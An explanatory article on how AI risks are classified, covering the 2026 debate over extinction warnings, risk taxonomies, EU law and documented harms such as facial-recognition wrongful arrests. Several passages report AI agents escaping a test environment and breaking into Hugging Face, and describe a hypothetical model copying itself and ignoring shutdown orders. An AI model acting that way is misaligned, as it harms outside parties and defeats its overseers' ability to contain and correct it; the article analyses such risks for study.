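# Ways of distinguishing AI risks beyond the choice between extinction and no danger

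## The two-sided debate over AI risk

People who study or criticise artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which dangers it poses, how large they are and which to deal with first. In public, the disagreement often shrinks to two positions: AI may wipe out humanity, or the danger is hype from companies with a product to sell. The latest round of that public dispute began with a resignation. Many researchers and critics accept neither position. They sort AI risks by cause, timing, severity, the capability a system would need or the strength of the evidence, and they reach different conclusions about different risks.

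### The dispute of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Coxon, 27, had spent three years working at OpenAI and then at Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage in building a language model. In a post on X quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI smarter than the most capable humans. He added that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

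Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He estimated a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* pointed out that the estimate was his own, not the company's. People also dispute whether anyone can reliably estimate the chance of such an event. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

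Coxon's complaint was narrower than the line about extinction suggests. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure around it, but not fake. He said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. According to Mint, he also told the news site Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a rival, but he feared that the race would eventually force it to do so.

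Within days, Elon Musk, who owns the competing company xAI, called the wave of warnings a trap and a psychological operation, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk califica las advertencias sobre la IA como "operación psicológica"* (2026). He was building on a post by Parker Thayer of Capital Research, a conservative think tank. Thayer had suggested, without conclusive proof, that the resignation opened a well-funded publicity campaign to help Democrats regulate AI. The venture capitalist David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump, had earlier made a similar charge, accusing Anthropic of using fear for "regulatory capture", which means persuading the state to write rules that suit established firms and keep newcomers out. From the left, Marx (2026) argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that predictions of disaster win press coverage and impress investors, while the greater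 threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves. Zeteo ran that essay as the second of a pair "from each side". In the first, the AI researcher Nate Soares argued that the threat to humanity is real.

The charge of hype combines several accusations: that the warnings sell products, that they win favourable laws, and that they serve a party. These concern the motives for a warning or its effects, and a self-serving warning can still be true. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That weakens the idea that he spoke for profit, though it is little evidence of how his words affect customers. Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or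 not", because a technology that could end civilisation can surely handle office email.

Alex Kantrowitz, in his newsletter Big Technology, took the opposite view of the effects. The warnings had politicians calling for hearings and pauses just as OpenAI and Anthropic needed growth to justify their valuations and prepare to list their shares. He thought that would make the warnings a massive failure as marketing. The two writers are guessing how different audiences will react, buyers in one case and legislators in the other, so both could be right. Kantrowitz also accepted that many people in Silicon Valley sincerely fear AI while dismissing their percentages as guesswork, two beliefs that the public argument tends to keep apart. He acknowledged that speaking out can make a whistleblower's career but said this does not invalidate the warning.

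Not everyone stayed on one side. On September 14, about a week after the resignation, Musk said on a podcast that when many people at Anthropic and OpenAI call their models very dangerous, "I think we should believe them." Legum (2026) reported the remark in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* but was unimpressed by the executives' new interest in safety because he saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its model development.

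The argument may have settled into two camps partly because of whom journalists ask. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* draws on the linguist Emily Bender, who objected to how journalists decided who counts as an expert. On this account, reporters defer to people inside the industry whether they praise the technology or fear it, and they ignore outside critics or label them sceptics. A critic who worries about surveillance or labour then appears in print mainly as someone who doubts that AI will end the world.

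### The one-sentence statement of 2023

Most of these moves date back at least three years. In March 2023 Musk and many others signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development. On May 30, 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the major AI companies had not signed the letter, but they signed this statement, which asked for much less. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023).

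The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later described a slow route to existential catastrophe that looks little like a sudden machine takeover, also signed. Leaders of Meta did not. People with such different views could sign the one-sentence statement because it gave no probability, date, mechanism or policy, which also left readers to supply their own mechanism.

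The statement's sponsors saw dangers besides extinction, though the sentence that the signatories endorsed and the newspapers printed did not mention them. The preamble refers to a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks" and explains that the most severe ones were hard to raise in public. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the web forum LessWrong, said more openly that the hope was to move the subject further into the Overton window, the range of ideas that respectable debate allows. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to address the harm that AI was already doing around the world. In it Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, named malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks.

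The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reported the same day that Kantrowitz had called the center's funding opaque and had speculated that the campaign might be connected with AI executives' calls for regulation. The newspaper noted that social media companies such as Facebook had asked for regulation before, and had then taken part when legislators wrote the laws. It also quoted its columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued that March that apocalyptic talk "serves your marketing strategy" for someone in Altman's position. Kantrowitz's doubts in 2023 are compatible with his defence of the researchers in 2026, since a warning can lose a company customers and still gain it influence over the law. Other critics objected that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm already under way, a claim about public attention that researchers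 can test.

### Seven terms

Much of the confusion comes from words that people use interchangeably, including two that describe how bad an outcome would be. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. For example, a superintelligent system could kill everyone because people are in the way of its goals. A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, which need not threaten humanity's survival. For example, a group could design a chemical weapon with an AI system's help and kill tens of thousands of people in a city.

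A *present harm* is a documented harm from an AI system already in use. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* gives the example of Lavender, an AI tool that the Israeli military used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, according to the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. The term does not specify how grave the harm is or what caused it.

Three more terms describe causes. *Misuse* is when people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, such as when a political operative uses a language model to flood voters with false messages tailored to each of them. An *accident* is harm that nobody intended, caused by an AI system's failure or careless use, such as when hospital software overlooks a tumour and the patient goes untreated. *Misalignment* is when an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models in an environment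 it believed was isolated. Hundreds of its agents, which are programs that act on their own over many steps, broke into the AI company Hugging Face in pursuit of a testing goal. Someone who blames the failed isolation more than the agents might call this an accident rather than misalignment, but both labels can fit.

Finally, *loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. An example would be a model that has copied itself to computers its developers cannot reach and keeps running after they order it to shut down.

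Because the terms describe different aspects of a risk, a single event can fall under several of them. The killings in Gaza are a present harm, and on the definition above they also count as misuse, though officers who regard the strikes as lawful would reject that label. One term also does not imply the next. A chatbot that flatters users when its developers wanted it to be candid is misaligned, but they can retrain it the following week. Misalignment becomes an existential risk only if the system can do enormous damage, people fail to stop it, and the damage is permanent.

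### Six questions in one

The question "Is AI dangerous?" includes at least six smaller questions: what the harm is, how many people it affects, when it comes, what causes it, what evidence there is, and whether anyone can reverse it. Two claims from the dispute of 2026 differ on these questions.

| | Hubinger's estimate | The reporting on Lavender |
|---|---|---|
| What harm? | Death | Death by bombing |
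| To how many? | All humans | The people on the lists, and the families at home with them |
| When? | Within the next decade | From the early stages of Israel's response to the attack of October 7, 2023 |
| By what cause? | A future system that nobody has learned to align | People using a tool that followed their orders |
| On what evidence? | A researcher's judgement about systems that do not yet exist | A journalist's investigation |
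| Reversible? | No | Not for the dead, though an army can stop using the tool |

The two claims do not conflict in any row. The Nation granted that the researchers' fears "can’t be completely dismissed" as fearmongering and called AI the most dangerous technology since nuclear weapons, but it held that the real threat now is people with obedient machines. The disagreement with Hubinger is mostly about which danger deserves attention first, which a yes-or-no question cannot capture. Opinion polls have the same problem. The data scientist David Shor found that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat" to humanity's survival. That 64% could include both people who consider even a small chance of extinction a threat and people who expect extinction within ten years.

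The people who gave the warnings distinguished between current and future systems. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes a CNN interview in which Coxon said there was "no risk of extinction" right now, because the worst that current models could do was to hack into something and damage infrastructure. Hubinger also called the risk from today's models low. Both men were worried about a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. Their view of what existing models can do may be closer to that of some of their critics than the headlines implied. The two sides disagree about what later systems will be able to do and how soon.

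Consistency does impose one limit. Extinction is itself a catastrophe, so over the same period nobody can coherently think AI more likely to kill everyone than to cause mass deaths:

P(extinction from AI) ≤ P(catastrophe from AI)

A person can think AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and still expect it to do serious harm. To take hypothetical numbers, someone could consistently give a 20% chance to an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people in the next ten years, a chance of less than one in a thousand to extinction over the same period, and near certainty to more fraud with cloned voices. These estimates do not determine which risk should take priority. The same person might put extinction first because it would be final, or fraud first because banks and police can act on it now.

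Five positions start by separating these questions, and some people hold more than one. The first is that governments and researchers should deal with the documented harms of existing systems before the possible harms of future ones. The second is that AI mainly amplifies dangers societies already face, such as cyberattacks and pandemics, so much of the remedy is stronger defences outside the AI models. The third is that danger should be judged capability by capability, and developers should tighten safeguards when a model reaches a preset level of ability. The fourth is that an existential catastrophe could build up from many smaller harms that weaken society, with no single decisive event. The fifth is that extinction belongs in its own category, because nobody could recover from it or learn from the mistake.

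## How classifications of AI risk are built

Researchers and governments have produced dozens of classifications of AI risk. Some sort risks by what causes the harm, some by the kind of harm, and some by several properties at once. Their makers had different uses in mind. An engineer tracing a failure needs to know its cause, while a regulator deciding which products to inspect needs to know where people use them.

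### Sorting by cause

By 2019 most analysts divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused a system or the system that went wrong. Policy then focuses on the same step. Governments try to stop misuse by limiting access to dangerous tools and punishing offenders, and engineers try to prevent accidents by making systems easier to interpret and more reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

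The two political scientists added a structural perspective. *Structural risk* is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions, without any single misuse or accident causing it. Suppose AI makes it possible to track missile submarines that no one could find before. A government that fears losing its submarines then has a reason to fire first in a crisis, even if every AI system works as designed and nobody misuses one.

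Incentives can also contribute to what looks like an ordinary accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the risk would have been much different if one person had behaved differently. If not, they recommend changing the conditions that everyone faces, through regulation, liability law or international agreements.

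Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, wanted a classification with no gaps, so they borrowed a method from safety engineers, who draw a tree of questions that places every possible failure on some branch. Their tree starts from any harm to society that involves AI. If no single group is mainly accountable for the technology, the harm is classed as "diffusion of responsibility". If a group is accountable but did not expect much impact, the harm is "bigger than expected". If the group expected a large impact but no substantial danger, it is "worse than expected". If the group foresaw danger but did not intend harm, it is wilful indifference. If the group intended harm, it is either criminal weaponisation or weaponisation by a state.

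A tree like this covers every case by construction, but that alone does not make it useful. Critch and Russell point out that sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would be just as complete. They argue that their own questions are useful because the answers suggest where to look for new risks and where to intervene. In an earlier scheme, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy assumed that each system's creators shared one intention, which left no place for harm from many systems interacting. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, trading algorithms from many firms reacted to one another and drove prices down, wiping over $1 trillion off US shares within minutes, although no one in particular was responsible.

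### Sorting by area of harm

A company reviewing a model before release may care more about which kinds of damage to test for than about who or what is to blame. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published a taxonomy in 2022 that suits this purpose. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the most widely used. It has six areas: malicious use, misinformation, representation and toxicity, information and safety, harm to people's autonomy and integrity, and damage to society, the economy or the environment. These are divided into 21 narrower categories, such as toxic content and environmental damage.

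Malicious use fits awkwardly in this list because it is a cause of harm, and false news that a propagandist produces with a language model could also be classed as misinformation. In 2023 Weidinger's group added a second way of classifying the same harms, by whether they originate in the system's technical capabilities, people's interaction with it, or its effects on society at large. Testing the model alone can find problems with its capabilities, but it cannot show how lonely users will come to depend on a chatbot.

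### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Many lists of AI risks are in circulation, and they often use one name for different risks or different names for the same risk. "Privacy" can mean that a model leaks personal details from its training data, or that a government watches its citizens. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes a public database built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to make the lists comparable. The database's March 2026 version holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 risks, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

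The researchers did not design their categories from scratch. They took existing taxonomies, tried to fit the collected risks into them, and revised the categories where the fit was poor. They ended with two classifications. The causal one, which adapts Yampolskiy's, has three variables:

- *Entity:* whether people or an AI system cause the risk by a decision or action.
- *Intent:* whether the harm is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal.
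- *Timing:* whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

Each variable also has an "other" value, for risks that combine the options or don't clearly fit one. The second classification extends the DeepMind areas of harm, mainly by adding a seventh domain for failures of the AI system itself.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
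| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of a shared sense of reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
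| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

Slattery and colleagues could place 1,480 of the risks in the causal scheme and 1,506 in the domains. Most of the rest lacked detail or did not describe a risk. They could not attribute 21% of the coded risks to either people or AI alone, because the original document was vague or the harm came from both together. Only 7% of the source documents mention risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% mention the welfare of AI systems. These figures measure how much attention researchers give to a risk, so a rarely discussed risk could still be large.

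### Categories for governments

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, has a simpler structure that sorts risks into three broad groups. Malicious use covers criminal uses of AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control, and systemic risks cover the labour market and human autonomy. These groups are enough for the report's purpose of telling policymakers what the research supports.

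The European Union's AI Act classifies AI partly by use in order to assign legal duties. It bans a few uses and labels others high-risk, including screening job applicants, assessing people's credit and running critical infrastructure. Companies that supply systems for high-risk uses must manage the risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. These duties may not apply to the same underlying software when it is used to recommend films.

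The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and whose eventual uses the developer cannot foresee. It places extra duties on developers of the most capable of these, which it describes as models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations qualifies. These developers must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply and specifies four systemic risks, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists as cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

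"Systemic" has at least two meanings in official use. A biological weapon designed with a model's help is a systemic risk under the EU's Code but a case of malicious use in the International AI Safety Report. Mass unemployment is a systemic risk in the International AI Safety Report but is not one of the Code's four systemic risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts causes into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk. Its use of "systemic" is close to the International AI Safety Report's, covering risks that emerge as AI spreads through society, whether in one decisive collapse or by slow accumulation.

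### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, partly fits several of these categories but none completely. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into the company's systems without any person ordering the attack.

In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's terms this was an accident, since the agents behaved in ways that OpenAI had not intended. Investigators who treat it as an accident would examine the isolation to find out which barrier failed and why nobody noticed sooner. Those who take the structural perspective would also ask, as after the Uber crash, whether competition or a deadline affected how much care went into the test. The answer might be no, but investigators who looked only at the software would never ask. The word "accident" also makes the event sound like a breakdown, although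 the agents needed considerable ability to break into another company, unlike a program that overlooks a tumour because it lacks ability.

Critch and Russell's tree starts with harm on the scale of a society, so a break-in at one company may not qualify. If it does, OpenAI is the one accountable creator, and the next answer depends on whether the technology is taken to be the test or the models. OpenAI presumably expected a contained test to have no effect outside the company, which leads to "bigger than expected", the type that includes laboratory leaks. But it surely expects its models to have a major impact on society, and its chief executive signed the 2023 statement about extinction. Treating the models as the technology therefore leads to wilful indifference, which is a much harsher classification of the same facts.

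Every question in the tree concerns the creators, so people working through it ask what the developer knew but learn nothing about the agents. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the tree also has no variable for whether people take part in causing the catastrophe, or how many do.

The MIT repository does have categories for what the agents did. The entity is AI, and the timing is pre-deployment if a test counts as coming before deployment, which would mean that a system with no outside users harmed outsiders. Intent is harder to code because the break-in was apparently a step towards the agents' goal but no part of OpenAI's, and the scheme does not specify whose goal matters. Among the domains, the event could go under AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous capabilities or multi-agent risks. Slattery and colleagues put each risk only in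 the category that fits best, so the count would leave out two of those three descriptions.

EU law would treat the case under its rules for developers of general-purpose models. The case combines two of the Code's four risks, loss of control and cyber offence. The high-risk track would not apply, because the agents were not being used for a purpose such as choosing job applicants or running a power station. Lawyers might still dispute whether the general-purpose duties applied, since the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Of the categories discussed here, only the legal ones can oblige a company to act, but they do not explain why the agents behaved as they did.

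### How the lists compare with recorded incidents

Rao and colleagues tested whether the people who write about AI risk worry about the harms that actually occur, by comparing what developers, researchers and journalists had recorded. Their source for developers was model cards, the short descriptions that accompany models on Hugging Face. In July 2024 they found 461,181 cards, of which 64,116 (14%) had a section on risks. Most of those sections were unfilled templates, and many others were copies. They used the language model GPT-4o and a manual check for duplicates to extract 2,863 distinct risks from the 2,672 cards with unique text.

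They compared these developers' concerns with 967 risks from an earlier version of the MIT repository and 869 incidents listed in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI failures, as of January 2025. Two domains made up most of the developers' mentions in model cards and about half of the recorded incidents: discrimination and toxicity (44% of mentions and 27% of incidents) and failures of the system itself (37% and 24%). The three sources differed more in the other domains.

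| Domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both overlook harms that depend on people deceiving people. The evidence about developers is fairly good, although their percentages include every copied card, so a few popular templates strongly affect the results. The evidence about researchers is weaker, because a taxonomy needs to list voice-cloning fraud only once, however often it occurs. The gap between 17% and 22% may therefore reflect the difference between counting kinds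 of harm and counting events.

The opposite gap, in socioeconomic harm, does not show that researchers exaggerate. Newspapers report a deepfake scam when it comes to light, but a slow fall in wages gives them no single event to report, and Rao and colleagues themselves regard the researchers' concern as forward-looking. The incident data also end in January 2025, well before hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face.

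A missing category can distort the results of a classification. The original DeepMind taxonomy had no category for a model that works badly, so when GPT-4o sorted the developers' risks by that taxonomy, it put such cases under representation and toxicity, which came to more than 62% of the total. Taken alone, that figure would suggest that developers were far more concerned with offensive content than they were. MIT's seventh domain corrects this by covering models that work badly.

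### Overlapping categories

Rao and colleagues checked GPT-4o's sorting against the labels that people had given the risks in the MIT repository, and the two agreed 83% of the time. Many of the disagreements were not clear mistakes. For example, one entry describes synthetic content that spreads false information, discriminates and leaks private data. MIT's coders filed it under discrimination and GPT-4o filed it under misinformation, and either is reasonable.

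The causal schemes have the same problem, most obviously with negligence. A company that releases a system after ignoring warnings has not misused it, yet "accident" may sound too forgiving. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* placed negligence between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents while still blaming Boeing for them, and that "structural" is the word that suggests no one in particular was at fault. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* adds that structural risks also overlap with accidents and misuse, as the Uber case did.

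Overlap between categories causes more problems when people compare categories or add them up than when they investigate a single event, to which they can apply two labels. In MIT's list, "cyberattacks and weapons" covers people who use AI to do harm, and "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities that could do harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. A terrorist who designs a virus with an AI system's help belongs in both, so a combined total would count the terrorist twice.

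### Which risks come first

Most of these schemes do not rank risks by importance. The MIT repository lists exposure to toxic content beside weapons of mass destruction, and the number of entries in a category shows only how often authors have mentioned it. Grey and Segerie also sort risks by severity, into individual and local harms, catastrophes from which humanity could recover, and existential risks from which it could not. Weighing a rare catastrophe against a common injury also requires comparing their probabilities.

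Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to make that comparison for MIT's 24 subdomains. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm it could cause between late 2025 and late 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy.

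The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies added no new safeguards. The average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for cyberattacks and weapons, 18.0% for concentration of power, 16.6% for competitive dynamics and 12.8% for false information. These five also had the highest average severity, but their scores ran only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5 and the two leading categories overlap, so the study gives little basis for saying which of the five is worst.

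The ranking also changes with the question. When Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to assume cost-effective precautions, competitive dynamics fell to 7%. Environmental harm, which is not among those five, was at 12%, the same as dangerous capabilities. When every expert could name three top concerns from the whole list, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, although it ranked 20th by severity. No risk was among the top three concerns of more than 26.8% of the experts.

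These are averages of opinion about the near future, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as measured frequencies. They are also of limited use in the argument about extinction because the scale stops at "catastrophic", so a $100 billion financial loss and the death of everyone receive the same score. Authors also define "catastrophe" differently. For Chin it might mean several million deaths, while Grey and Segerie reserve the term for events that affect about a tenth of the world's population.

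### From hazard to harm

Even a ranked list does not explain how a capable model would lead to a million deaths. Chin argues that warnings about extinction are mostly vague on this point, and that fixed categories are a poor fit for a fast-changing technology. One of the two parts of Chin's proposed remedy is to describe each risk along seven dimensions instead of assigning it to a single category. The table shows Chin's description of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk, and applies the same dimensions to the Hugging Face break-in.

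| Dimension | CBRN risk | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Intent: deliberate or not | Deliberate | Not deliberate on OpenAI's part |
| Competency: the model succeeds at something harmful, or fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Entity: people, AI or both | People | AI |
| Polarity: one agent or several | One | Several |
| Linearity: a direct chain of causes, or feedback and cascades | Direct | Unclear |
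| Reach: harm to those involved, or to outsiders | Those involved | Outsiders |
| Order: a direct effect, or a consequence of one | Direct | Direct |

Overlap is no longer a problem, because nobody has to choose between "multi-agent" and "dangerous capability". Chin also attaches precautions to the values. Deliberate harm calls for checks on customers' identities, competent systems call for tests of their abilities, and groups of agents call for a map of how they interact. Assigning the values still takes judgement. Chin marks the reach of CBRN risk as internal, meaning the harm falls mainly on those directly involved, yet most victims of a released pathogen would have had nothing to do with the attack or the model.

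The other part is a pathway model, which traces how a *hazard* (a potential source of harm) can lead to an *event* and then to its *consequences*. In Chin's biological example, the hazard is a model with dangerous biological knowledge, the event is the release of an agent such as a virus, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin treats the capability as a hazard rather than a harm because the same knowledge is also useful for medical research. Leading AI companies reason similarly when they set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards.

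For the break-in, the hazard would be agents able to attack computer systems, the event their escape from the test environment, and the consequence the intrusion at Hugging Face. Different precautions apply at each step. OpenAI could have tested less capable agents, isolated them better, or watched for unexpected traffic and stopped the run, and Hugging Face could have had stronger defences. Someone who classified the break-in only as "misalignment" might consider changing the agents' goals but miss these other precautions.

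A pathway model covers only the scenario its creator thought of. Chin works through an example for each of six kinds of catastrophe, but a biological attack alone could happen in many other ways. The models are also not quantitative, so they can show where a safeguard would stop the chain of events but not how much it would reduce the risk.

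## The case for putting documented harms first

Many critics of the extinction warnings want governments and researchers to deal first with harms that have already happened. They argue that people can measure these harms and name the victims, that remedies exist, and that courts can already hold companies and officials responsible. Investigators can also trace how such a harm happened, rather than imagine it, by reading the police file, questioning the company and looking for the step at which someone could have intervened.

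Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, are known for this kind of evidence. In 2018 the two computer scientists tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A company can try to reduce such an error rate, and a regulator can check whether it has succeeded.

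*AI and the falling sky*, a 2024 paper by Jecker, Atuire and three other ethicists, compares the extinction warnings to a Buddhist story in which a ripe fruit falls on a hare's head, the hare decides that the world is ending, and its panic starts a stampede. The paper still takes existential risk seriously, but calls for a "wide-angle lens" that also takes in other dangers and gives special attention to groups that societies have long disadvantaged. The argument is about priorities, so it could be right even if advanced AI does carry some chance of extinction.

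### Three documented harms

In July 2025 US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Police in Fargo had found her through Clearview AI's facial recognition software, which compares a photograph with a database of faces and returns possible matches. Her lawsuit alleges that the detective had nothing to corroborate the match, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. She spent nearly six months in jail and lost her home, car and belongings before prosecutors dropped the charges. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, citing the complaint, reports that police in neighbouring West Fargo had seen the same match but declined to seek charges because nobody had corroborated it.

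Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail in Missouri because he could not pay a $75,000 bond. Police had run a blurry image of an attacker in a hood and a medical mask through a database of mugshots, and his face was among the results. He has since added Amazon Web Services to his lawsuit, blaming its Rekognition software. Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit* reports the company's reply that its terms forbid police to use the face comparison feature in criminal investigations, and that it does not know exactly how the St. Louis police used it.

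In Kentucky, a detective matched a man who had tried to cash a suspicious cheque with Alain Vizcay Osorio, who was at work in Nebraska at the time. Images in the court file show two men with little in common beyond being Black and having facial hair, according to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit, though no court has yet found the detective liable. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge's view that police may not arrest anyone on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

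In June 2026, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology. By September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a group that studies police technology, knew of at least 16. These numbers are small, but they are minimums. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union says that police sometimes deliberately avoid recording that they used AI, so a defendant may never find out.

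Another documented harm is sexual imagery made with AI without the subject's consent. The news reports collected for *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) include coverage of fake nude images of the singer Taylor Swift and warnings about AI-generated child abuse material. Fairly ordinary laws can provide a remedy. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim's request.

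Chatbots have also played a part in serious harm. One called Sarai encouraged Jaswant Singh Chail to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and in December 2021 he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow. In Florida, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its chatbots. A federal judge let most of the case proceed in 2025. Causation is harder to establish in these cases than in a wrongful arrest, because a lonely or disturbed person might have done the same without the chatbot.

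The cases support the claim about identifiable victims better than the claim about remedies. Under police policy in both Florence, Kentucky, and North Dakota, a facial recognition match was already not enough on its own, but detectives allegedly relied on one anyway. Enforcement seems to be missing, and that may be no easier to fix than inventing a safeguard. Lipps does have someone to sue, but responsibility is less clear than the argument suggests, since Amazon can point to its terms of service and a jury may have to divide the blame among a vendor, a police department and a detective.

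### Who leads the debate

Jecker and colleagues also object to who is giving the warnings. AI companies profit from AI, so relying on them for ethical guidance creates a conflict of interest. They cite Stanford University's finding that authors with industry ties published 71% more on AI ethics than academics between 2014 and 2022. They also cite a global review of 84 sets of ethical guidelines, none from Africa or South America.

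People left out of these discussions are often missing from the data too. An average American household can produce a new data point every six seconds, while the average household in Mozambique, where about 90% of people lack internet access, produces none. A medical system trained on such data may serve Mozambicans badly without its developers noticing. *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (BMJ, 2024), a short companion piece by the ethicists, proposes starting with the power of the largest AI companies and working with the communities that AI harms.

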